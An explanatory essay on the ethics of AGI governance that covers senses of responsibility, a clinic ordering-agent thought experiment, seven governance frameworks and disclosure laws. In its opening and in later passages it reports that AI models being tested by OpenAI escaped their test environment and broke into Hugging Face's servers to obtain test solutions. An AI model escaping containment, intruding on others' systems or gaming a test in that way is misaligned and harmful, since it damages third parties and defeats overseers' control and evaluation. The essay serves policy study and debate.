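# Ethics of AGI governance: transparency, accountability and responsibility for autonomous decisions

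## What transparency, accountability and responsibility mean when a machine acts

The ethics of AGI governance is the study of how people should oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI) and who should answer for any harm it causes. In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported that month that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to the test. Nobody had ordered an attack on another company, and OpenAI's later technical report called the models' actions "unintended".

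Someone who asks whether OpenAI was responsible for the break-in could be asking whether its models caused it, whether anyone on its staff deserves blame, who has to repair the damage, or who has to pay. These questions can have different answers, and much of the disagreement about governing AGI comes from people addressing different ones.

### AGI and autonomous agents

AGI is, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. Which work, which people and how to measure the match are all debatable. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, refers to "economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats company definitions of this kind as political instruments. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves the economy out. It defines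 AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it adapts psychological tests designed for people to score ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57% overall and 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but its result shows a weakness that a definition based on paid work would not have singled out.

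The disagreement became very public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. No generally accepted test exists, and results on the tests people do use can vary widely with the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

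The researchers Musser interviewed that month for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* disagreed just as much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early figure in the field, thinks today's systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power for even the simplest query. More capability will probably not end this dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted.

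Questions of responsibility mostly don't depend on settling this argument. The difficulty starts as soon as a system acts without a person approving what it does, and systems far short of AGI have done that for years. In the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes an IBM slide from 1979: "a computer can never be held accountable". Goetze's examples, none of them a general intelligence, are programs that screen job applicants, estimate students' grades or direct police patrols.

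It matters more whether the system is an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. "Agent" has no agreed definition either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires the language model to direct its own steps and use of tools. The survey treats being an agent as a matter of degree along several dimensions, one of which is autonomy.

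Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The lowest level is a system that can carry out a single automated task, and the highest is one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. A system gains autonomy only as people direct it less often or less firmly.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that a more capable model is not automatically a more autonomous one. Its framework grades an agent by the role left to the user, and it varies that role while holding the model, the tools and the request constant. For example, the same model can either draft an email for someone to send or send the email itself. If the paper is right, then for most autonomous agents somebody decided how much the system could do alone, and that decision is a natural place to look for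 responsibility. The July intrusion doesn't fit this account well, because the models ended up with far more freedom to act than OpenAI had designed for them.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes two senses of autonomy. The negative sense is functioning without human intervention, and the positive sense is being able to weigh things up and decide on that basis. Engineers usually mean the negative sense, while philosophers who make autonomy a requirement for blame mean the positive one. An agent that runs unattended all weekend is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but that does not mean anyone could sensibly blame it.

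### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose a clinic buys access to a general-purpose model from its developer, the organisation that trains a model and makes it available. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations. It connects the model to its stock list and wholesaler account, creating an agent that can place orders. On Friday a nurse tells the agent to restock a children's syrup. The nurse is the user, the person who instructs the system in a given case. The wholesaler has run out of the usual strength, so the agent orders a syrup with the same name but five times the strength. Nobody looks at the order. On Monday a child takes the usual spoonful and falls ill.

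Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. The agent is causally responsible because its order put the wrong bottle on the shelf. So are the nurse whose instruction started the agent and the driver who delivered the box. Since many parties can contribute to the same outcome, causal responsibility alone does little to establish who is to blame.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. Suppose the clinic's manager knew that the agent had ordered the wrong strength twice in the spring, but turned off human approval of each order because it was slowing things down. The manager would then be a fitting target of blame, but the nurse, whom nobody had told, would not. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, which can include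 giving a command that someone else carries out, but that a person can be causally involved without being morally responsible. The chapter adds that someone can be a fitting target of blame without being punished, because the wrong may be too small to deserve punishment.

A third sense is forward-looking and concerns what somebody ought to do. Some of these duties come with a role and exist before anything has gone wrong. For example, whoever stocks the clinic's medicine cupboard ought to read the labels. Other duties arise from the harm, and Goetze compares these to the duties of a parent whose child has misbehaved. We do not blame the parent as if they had done it, but we expect an apology, an explanation and some effort to put things right. In the clinic's case, the developer might have the heaviest duty of this kind, even if it had taken every reasonable care, because only the developer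 can correct the model and warn every other clinic that uses it.

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The clinic's medical director may have been on holiday that Friday and may never have heard of the ordering agent. The health inspectorate can still summon the director, ask why the clinic let software buy medicine unchecked, and close the dispensary if the answer is poor. Goetze shows what people lose when nobody has to answer for a decision. When a bank employee refuses a loan, the applicant can ask for the reasons, dispute them, and appeal to a supervisor or a regulator. An applicant refused by a program may get no reasons and may not know whom to petition, however accurate the program is.

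Accountability depends on transparency, which means making information about a system or its maker available to those who need it. The inspectorate cannot judge the director fairly without finding out what the developer had told the clinic about wrong orders. Accountability also depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did and on whose authority. Here that requires a record of the nurse's instruction, the agent's search, the substitution and the setting that let the order through. Without such a record, people may know that an agent caused the harm but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face was in this position for some days in July. It had traced the break-in to an autonomous agent but could not name the model that powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

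Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. Depending on the country's law, the company that owns the clinic may have to pay for its manager's carelessness although the company's owners did nothing blameworthy, and the manager may pay nothing. Legislators' reasons for this arrangement have little to do with who deserves to pay. The company has money and insurance, and the prospect of paying gives it a motive to supervise its managers.

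### The control and knowledge conditions

If instead the agent had never ordered a wrong strength before, and the manager had tested it for months before switching off the approval step, it would be much less clear that anybody was to blame. But the child would be just as ill. The inspectorate would still want an explanation, the developer should still correct the model, and the owner might well still have to pay.

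Blame has conditions that the other senses of responsibility do not require. The control condition is that the person had enough control over the outcome to be blamed for it. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen.

Both descend from Aristotle's account of voluntary action in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle observed that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and said that force and ignorance make an act involuntary. An act is forced when its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. The ignorance that excuses is ignorance of the particulars of what one is doing. One of Aristotle's examples closely resembles a medical case: a person gives someone a drink to save their life, and it kills them. Aristotle did not accept every plea of ignorance,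 however. He noted that lawmakers punish people who are themselves to blame for not knowing, such as the drunk and the careless. We apply the same standard today when we say that someone should have known. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing that the rules forbid it. The driver remains responsible for the accident because knowing the rules is part of a driver's job.

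The two conditions are clear enough in ordinary cases, but an autonomous agent raises the question of what exactly a person must control. Goetze describes the usual requirement as control over "your actions causing the thing". The clinic's manager easily meets it, having freely switched off the approval step. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, whose position the handbook chapter sets out in order to reject, also require control over the course of events once it is under way. The manager was at home on Friday evening while the agent compared syrups, and so did not have that control.

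The knowledge condition also has a weaker and a more demanding version. Perhaps the manager only had to foresee that an ordering agent will sometimes order the wrong thing, which anyone could have done. Or perhaps the manager had to foresee something closer to what happened, that a product might be replaced by one with the same name but a different strength, which months of testing had given no reason to expect. Goetze notes that even specialists often cannot explain why a machine-learning system produced a given output, so the more demanding version is very hard to satisfy.

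If the conditions for responsibility are lenient, almost everybody who puts an agent to work is a candidate for blame when it goes wrong. Nearly everybody is excused under demanding conditions, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where holding someone responsible seems called for but no one meets the conditions.

### What developers, deployers and users control and know

The developer, the deployer and the user also control and know different things. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", decides how to train the model and which safeguards to build in. It knows how the model behaved in testing but often doesn't know what customers will use it for. The deployer decides which tools and accounts the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and it knows its own business far better than it knows the model. The user gives the instruction, can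 sometimes stop the agent, and knows what the task is for.

Users may know little beyond that. Lassiter and Bent report research by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure what the agents could do and what they themselves were supposed to do. Some misjudged when a human needed to take over. Others hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent might go in carrying them out. It would be harsh to say these users should have known better, at least where nobody had given them the means to.

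In the clinic case, the developer may have seen in testing that its model tends to substitute a similar product when the right one is unavailable, but it did not know that anyone would let the model buy medicine. The clinic knew that a syrup at five times the strength is dangerous, but did not know that the model made substitutions. Together they had the knowledge to prevent the harm. If the developer had published its finding, the clinic could not have claimed that it had no way of knowing, and some of the blame would have moved from the developer to the clinic. Disclosure therefore changes what each party should have known beforehand, as well as helping investigators afterwards. This gives developers a reason to disclose, but also a reason to bury a warning in a long document that few clinics will read.

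One party can hold more than one of the three roles. A clinic could train its own model, and a doctor working alone could be both deployer and user. In July 2026 OpenAI held all three roles because it had trained the models, ran them on its own systems and set their tasks. Blame therefore need not be divided between companies, but that doesn't settle whether anyone inside OpenAI had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

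## What proposed AGI governance frameworks ask for

Proposals for governing AGI range from academic papers to pledges that companies have signed at the White House. Nearly all call for transparency and accountability. They differ more on what developers must disclose and who can force them to disclose it. Few say who should be held responsible when a system causes harm that nobody told it to cause.

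### Principles and the objection to them

The agreement on transparency and accountability is older than the current interest in AGI. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covers 84 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and responsibility in 60, and no principle appeared in all 84. The documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability. They differed on whether developers, institutions or a whole industry were responsible, and on whether an AI system could itself be held to account.

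Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that such lists settle little. Many of them resemble the principles of medical ethics, which guide practice because doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, have a long professional tradition that gives the principles a concrete meaning, and can lose their licence. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect, and no professional body can bar them from practising. Two companies can therefore both endorse "accountability" and mean quite different things by it without risking anything.

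Defenders of non-binding principles usually argue that they prepare the ground for law, and there is some truth in this. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven non-binding requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, refers to them in its preamble. But a company can also cite its principles as a reason why no law is needed, and the defenders' argument gives no way to predict which will happen. So it seems fair to ask of any framework whether somebody could enforce it as it stands.

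### Seven frameworks and their standing

Four of the seven frameworks in the table below come from academic journals or preprint servers. *Navigating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (Bikkasani, 2024) reviews the effects of AGI on areas ranging from jobs to energy use and proposes a new regulator. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper after peer review, but the proposal is short and gives little detail on how the regulator would work.

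*Polycentric Governance of Sentient Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It adapts the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, such as fisheries, through several levels of authority at once. Its proposals are more specific than Bikkasani's, but its facts need checking. For example, it puts the yearly energy use of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at 52 to 62 million gigawatt-hours, which is more electricity than the whole world generates in a year.

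*Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, offers draft articles for a worldwide agreement as a starting point for discussion. It ends with a long list of open questions, including whether anyone would have to formally adopt the constitution.

Corona Fraga and Díaz (2025), in *Principios para gobernar la Inteligencia General Artificial (AGI)*, draw seven principles from a review of earlier work: transparency, responsibility, doing good and avoiding harm, fairness, control, robustness, and collaboration between industry and the community. They also propose indicators for measuring whether a developer follows each one. The paper reports that AGI systems with clear lines of responsibility are less likely to suffer catastrophes, but the evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests, since the paper defines AGI as hypothetical.

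The other three have institutional backing. An expert panel wrote *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former presidents of the Assembly. The panel included prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but states don't have to follow its advice.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers the agents that businesses use now, not AGI. The authority revised it this year after feedback from more than 60 companies, and it includes case studies of how some of those companies work.

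President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is vaguer than some of the academic proposals but probably deserves more weight than any of them, because the companies that would have to change their conduct have promised to do so.

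| Framework | What developers or deployers disclose | Who answers for autonomous acts | Who enforces | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikkasani | Enough for auditors or regulators to examine a system | Left open | A national AGI agency | Penalties of unstated size |
| *Polycentric Governance* | Incidents, vulnerabilities, patterns of misuse | Developers, through strict liability; also the AGI, as a legal entity | A panel of experts on state pay | Loss of licence |
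| Smitsman and colleagues | Records of design and decisions; audit findings | Developers and deployers, in shares left open | A global Governance Council | Emergency intervention; loss of reputation scores |
| Corona Fraga and Díaz | Explanations of decisions; public reports | "Stakeholders", in shares left open | Regulators or committees | Unstated "consequences" |
| UN panel | Information on progress towards AGI | Left open | States, and possibly a UN agency | A matter for treaty negotiations |
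| IMDA | What an agent can do and which data it can reach | The deployer | The deployer itself, partly through contracts | No penalty in the guidance itself |
| White House Accord | A roadmap for safety controls | Not among the dated commitments | Company boards, with outside auditors | No legal penalty |

### What developers would have to disclose

Companies guard the workings of their systems as trade secrets, and Bikkasani treats this as the main obstacle to transparency. As a compromise, Bikkasani proposes letting third-party auditors or regulators examine a system without publishing its details.

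Smitsman and colleagues would go further and record an AGI's design, decisions and performance on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. Where full publication would be unsafe, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Independent auditors would publish their findings. Such a ledger might have helped Hugging Face in July, when it could not tell whose model had broken into its servers. But a record kept inside a test environment may stop when the agent gets out.

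Corona Fraga and Díaz suggest measuring transparency by, among other things, the number of public reports a developer issues each year and the percentage of decisions that come with a traceable explanation. A company could satisfy the first measure by publishing many uninformative reports. The second is better, but IMDA warns that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain why it acted. The same warning applies to the "audit trail" proposed in *Polycentric Governance*, which would display each stage of an AGI's analysis up to its final output.

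IMDA puts more emphasis on recording what an agent did. It advises deployers to look for products that log each use of a tool and give every agent its own identity. An investigator could use such a log to reconstruct how the clinic's wrong order happened without trusting the model's explanation. IMDA also advises deployers to tell users which actions an agent can take, which data it can reach and what the users themselves must do.

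The UN panel was more concerned with what governments know. It recommended a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn states early of dangers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump by supporters of AI regulation, urged the administration in September to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The signatories objected to a "confidential process" that gives the government priority access. Outsiders cannot judge whether a review was strict if they cannot read the standard that reviewers apply.

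### Who would enforce the rules

Bikkasani proposes a national agency that would monitor compliance, investigate violations and impose penalties, alongside an oversight board of experts in fields such as ethics and law. The design is conventional, and a government could build it. The paper does not specify what a company would be penalized for or how large the penalties would be.

*Polycentric Governance* proposes three levels of oversight. At the lowest, the AGI checks its own output against ethical principles and passes doubtful cases up. At the next, ethicists inside the company review those cases and test the system. At the top, an independent panel must approve the system before its release, and the state can withdraw the developer's licence. The best idea in the paper is that the state appoints and pays the ethicists at both upper levels, so their salaries do not depend on pleasing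 the developer. The lowest level is much less convincing, because a faulty system may also fail to recognise its own faults.

At the international level, the main difficulty is getting anyone to submit to governance. Smitsman and colleagues would let their Governance Council intervene when an AGI clearly and imminently threatens public safety, while a second council, on ethics, would only advise. Repeat offenders could lose the reputation tokens that give them influence within the scheme, but this would not affect a developer who had never joined. The UN panel took a more familiar approach. It proposed a framework convention among states, with stricter measures for riskier systems, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. The convention and any such agency would depend on governments agreeing to them.

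The White House Accord already has signatories. It set out four commitments in September without dates, and the administration published deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

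Under the accord, each company chooses and pays the auditor who can question it and judge its conduct, and the company's own board can impose consequences. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is "morally binding" and leaves scope for federal legislation later. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly defended it in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

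The argument that principles prepare the ground for law is stronger for the accord than it was for the 2019 guidelines, because anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap by the end of the year. The audits could also matter after an accident, even without a penalty for ignoring them, because a board that had been warned about a weakness could hardly claim that it did not know.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

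David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. The charge has some basis, since a large company can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a newcomer. But almost every safety rule costs small firms proportionally more, so this alone is a weak reason to prefer a voluntary promise. A better test is whether the government could use its blocking power against Anthropic itself, which can't be determined from an outline.

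### Who would answer for an autonomous act

If all of these bodies existed and the clinic's agent still ordered a syrup at five times the usual strength, most of the frameworks would give investigators plenty of documentation but would not specify who should be held accountable for the order.

Bikkasani argues that responsibility becomes harder to attribute as systems grow more autonomous, and lists developers, deploying organisations and the AGI itself among those who might be held responsible. The paper calls for clear guidelines, but its own governance framework does not provide them.

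Smitsman and colleagues propose "immutable liability tracks" for those who develop and deploy AGI. In the clinic's case, such a track could show who trained the model, who connected it to the wholesaler and who switched off human approval. This would greatly improve traceability, but it would not establish how to divide the blame between the developer and the clinic.

Corona Fraga and Díaz recommend distributing responsibility among stakeholders and suggest measuring this by counting the organisations that have a formal role. This indicator could easily be misleading. If ten organisations each hold a small, overlapping share of responsibility, the count rises, but an injured person finds it harder to get an answer from any of them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which it is difficult to blame any one person because many contributed a little.

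*Polycentric Governance* proposes extending to AGI the strict product liability that applies to cars and aeroplanes, under which a maker pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. It also proposes recognising AGI as a legal entity with rights and obligations equal to a human's. The paper does not explain how the two proposals would work together. If the AGI has obligations of its own, its developer could argue that the AGI should be held responsible first, which would weaken the liability rule.

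Singapore's framework is the clearest of the seven on this question. IMDA states that "organisations and humans remain accountable for the decisions and actions of agents" they deploy. It then sets out how a deployer should divide the work internally. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams look for weaknesses. Employees who use agents follow the rules and report faults.

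The accounting firm PwC Singapore gave an example of how this works for a system that drafts sections of reports. A named "use case owner" remains accountable for the system's responsible use, so PwC would know whom to ask first if a false figure reached a client. A separate team maintains the system, and subject specialists have to check each draft before anyone relies on it. The case study is PwC's own description, though, and does not test whether these arrangements prevent mistakes.

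IMDA also advises deployers to set limits on what an agent can do before it starts work. The limits should be built into the system wherever possible, such as by denying the agent access to a tool, because an agent may ignore an instruction. Dayos, an automation company, scores each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for the next 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

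The guidance recommends human approval for irreversible actions such as payments, and checks that approvers are not approving everything without review. By that standard, the clinic's manager was wrong to switch off approval for medicine orders, even after months of testing.

The guidance offers less on the developer's share of responsibility. IMDA tells deployers to settle it by contract, covering matters such as security and performance, and to reconsider using the agent if the contract leaves gaps. A bank may be able to negotiate such terms with a large AI developer, but a small clinic will more likely have to accept the developer's standard terms or do without the agent. The contract would also decide only how the developer and deployer split the cost, not what either owes the child who drank the syrup, who was not a party to it.

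## Transparency about how AI systems are developed

A clinic that has to accept a developer's standard terms can still protect its patients if it knows how the model tends to go wrong. Someone at the developer first has to notice the problem and write it down, and the warning then has to reach a person who can act on it. Information can be lost at every step. A law that only requires publication does little about the earlier steps, because the company may never have looked for the problem.

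### From the company to the public

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much a finding can change when a company publishes it. One section dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that helps to build its successors could improve faster than people can check it. The public version said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was not false, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

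METR could make the comparison because Anthropic had given it both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose this, so readers at least know that they are taking the conclusions largely on METR's word.

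A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Parliament and the public therefore have only the conclusions, without the evidence that METR has seen.

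Outside testers see what a company agrees to show them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which found few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. This is a fairly good record, but it covers only companies that chose to give METR access.

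### What the rules require

| Instrument | Who receives what | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Public: test results, known risks, safeguards | Voluntary in itself | Nobody, unless a law requires the contents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Authorities: technical documentation on request. Business customers: capabilities and limits. Public: summary of training content | Applies since 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
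| EU Code of Practice | EU AI Office: detailed risk reports. Public: some summaries | Published 10 July 2025; voluntary | Nobody, but the Act still applies |
| California's SB 53 | Public: safety framework, transparency reports. State: summaries of internal risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Mainly the state attorney general |

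A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe what the model can do, how the company tested it and which risks it found. Companies began writing system cards voluntarily, so they could also choose not to. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The cards for leading models are public and now often run to more than a hundred pages, but a specialist will learn far more from them than a non-specialist such as a clinic manager.

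The EU's AI Act is more specific than the American laws about who must receive which information. A developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, and show this documentation to the authorities if they ask. It must also give businesses that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

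A European clinic that built its own ordering agent could rely on the duty towards businesses. A tendency to substitute similar products looks like a limitation the developer should disclose. However, the Act's list of minimum contents mostly covers items such as file formats, licences and training data, so a developer could provide everything on the list without mentioning substitutions.

The Code of Practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its standard form shows which information is meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for business customers. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, but publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. When the Code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that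 don't sign must still comply with the Act, though they may have to work harder to prove that they do.

California's SB 53 is the weaker successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

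New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's cap is $1 million per violation. These sums are small for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold for the stricter duties in both states. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general has set up a dedicated team to enforce the law.

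Some of the information that *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires in a transparency report is trivial, such as the developer's web address and the languages the model supports. Larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public might never have known about the redactions in METR's case if its agreement with Anthropic had not allowed METR to mention them. New York law requires developers to disclose redactions in their own reports.

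Illinois has passed a similar law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey defends all three states' approach. He argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start. That is a reasonable argument for starting with transparency, provided that the laws cover the systems that matter.

### What the state laws leave out

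The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most ordinary harm. In the text adopted by the New York State Legislature, it means a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A child made ill by the wrong syrup falls far below this threshold, so a developer could comply fully with the law without telling the clinic that its model substitutes products.

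Both states also define a frontier model by computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. New York counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Neither law requires a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however capable it is. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, stayed below the threshold. Kaplan also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used.

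backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, took this as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded the threshold. Either way, outsiders had to wait for the company to tell them roughly where its models stood, and they still cannot tell exactly which ones the law covers.

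Public transparency reports also leave a gap before release, because a developer must publish one only when it makes a frontier model available to others. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents in the July intrusion into Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released. New York's rules will require the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public will not be able to request it. Confidentiality is sensible while a model is still secret, but a confidential summary would not have warned Hugging Face.

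### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much the main developers make public. Developers are scored on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. One question in the early editions, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. Others concern how a company built its model, how the model works and how customers use it.

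*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reports an average score of about 40 out of 100, compared with 37 in the first edition in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

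The fall from 58 to 40 partly reflects changes to the index, so it does not mean that companies became a third more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its questions for the first time and made them harder. It also added four companies, all with low scores: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and the two at the bottom. Without these four, the average of the remaining nine would have been close to 50, so the newcomers explain roughly half of the fall. The harder questions may explain much of the rest.

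Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes three groups of companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all of them were in the middle group. The Index attributes this to big companies wanting to avoid an embarrassing rank but gaining little by being very open. This explanation fits the scores, but it is a guess about motives. IBM shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value documentation more than the public does, and it has less to lose from revealing the methods behind the most advanced models.

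Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice also scored above average. The scores don't show whether the Code made these companies more open or whether companies that were already open were more willing to sign it.

### Explaining a single decision

Even if the company had a perfect score, the clinic would still not know why its agent chose that particular syrup. Openness about development means disclosing a model's data, training method, tests and safeguards, whereas explaining a decision means giving the reasons for one output. Developers train these models by adjusting billions of numbers until they perform well, rather than by writing rules such as "if the usual strength is missing, buy another". A company can therefore publish the training procedure and even all the numbers without anyone being able to identify which ones led to the wrong bottle.

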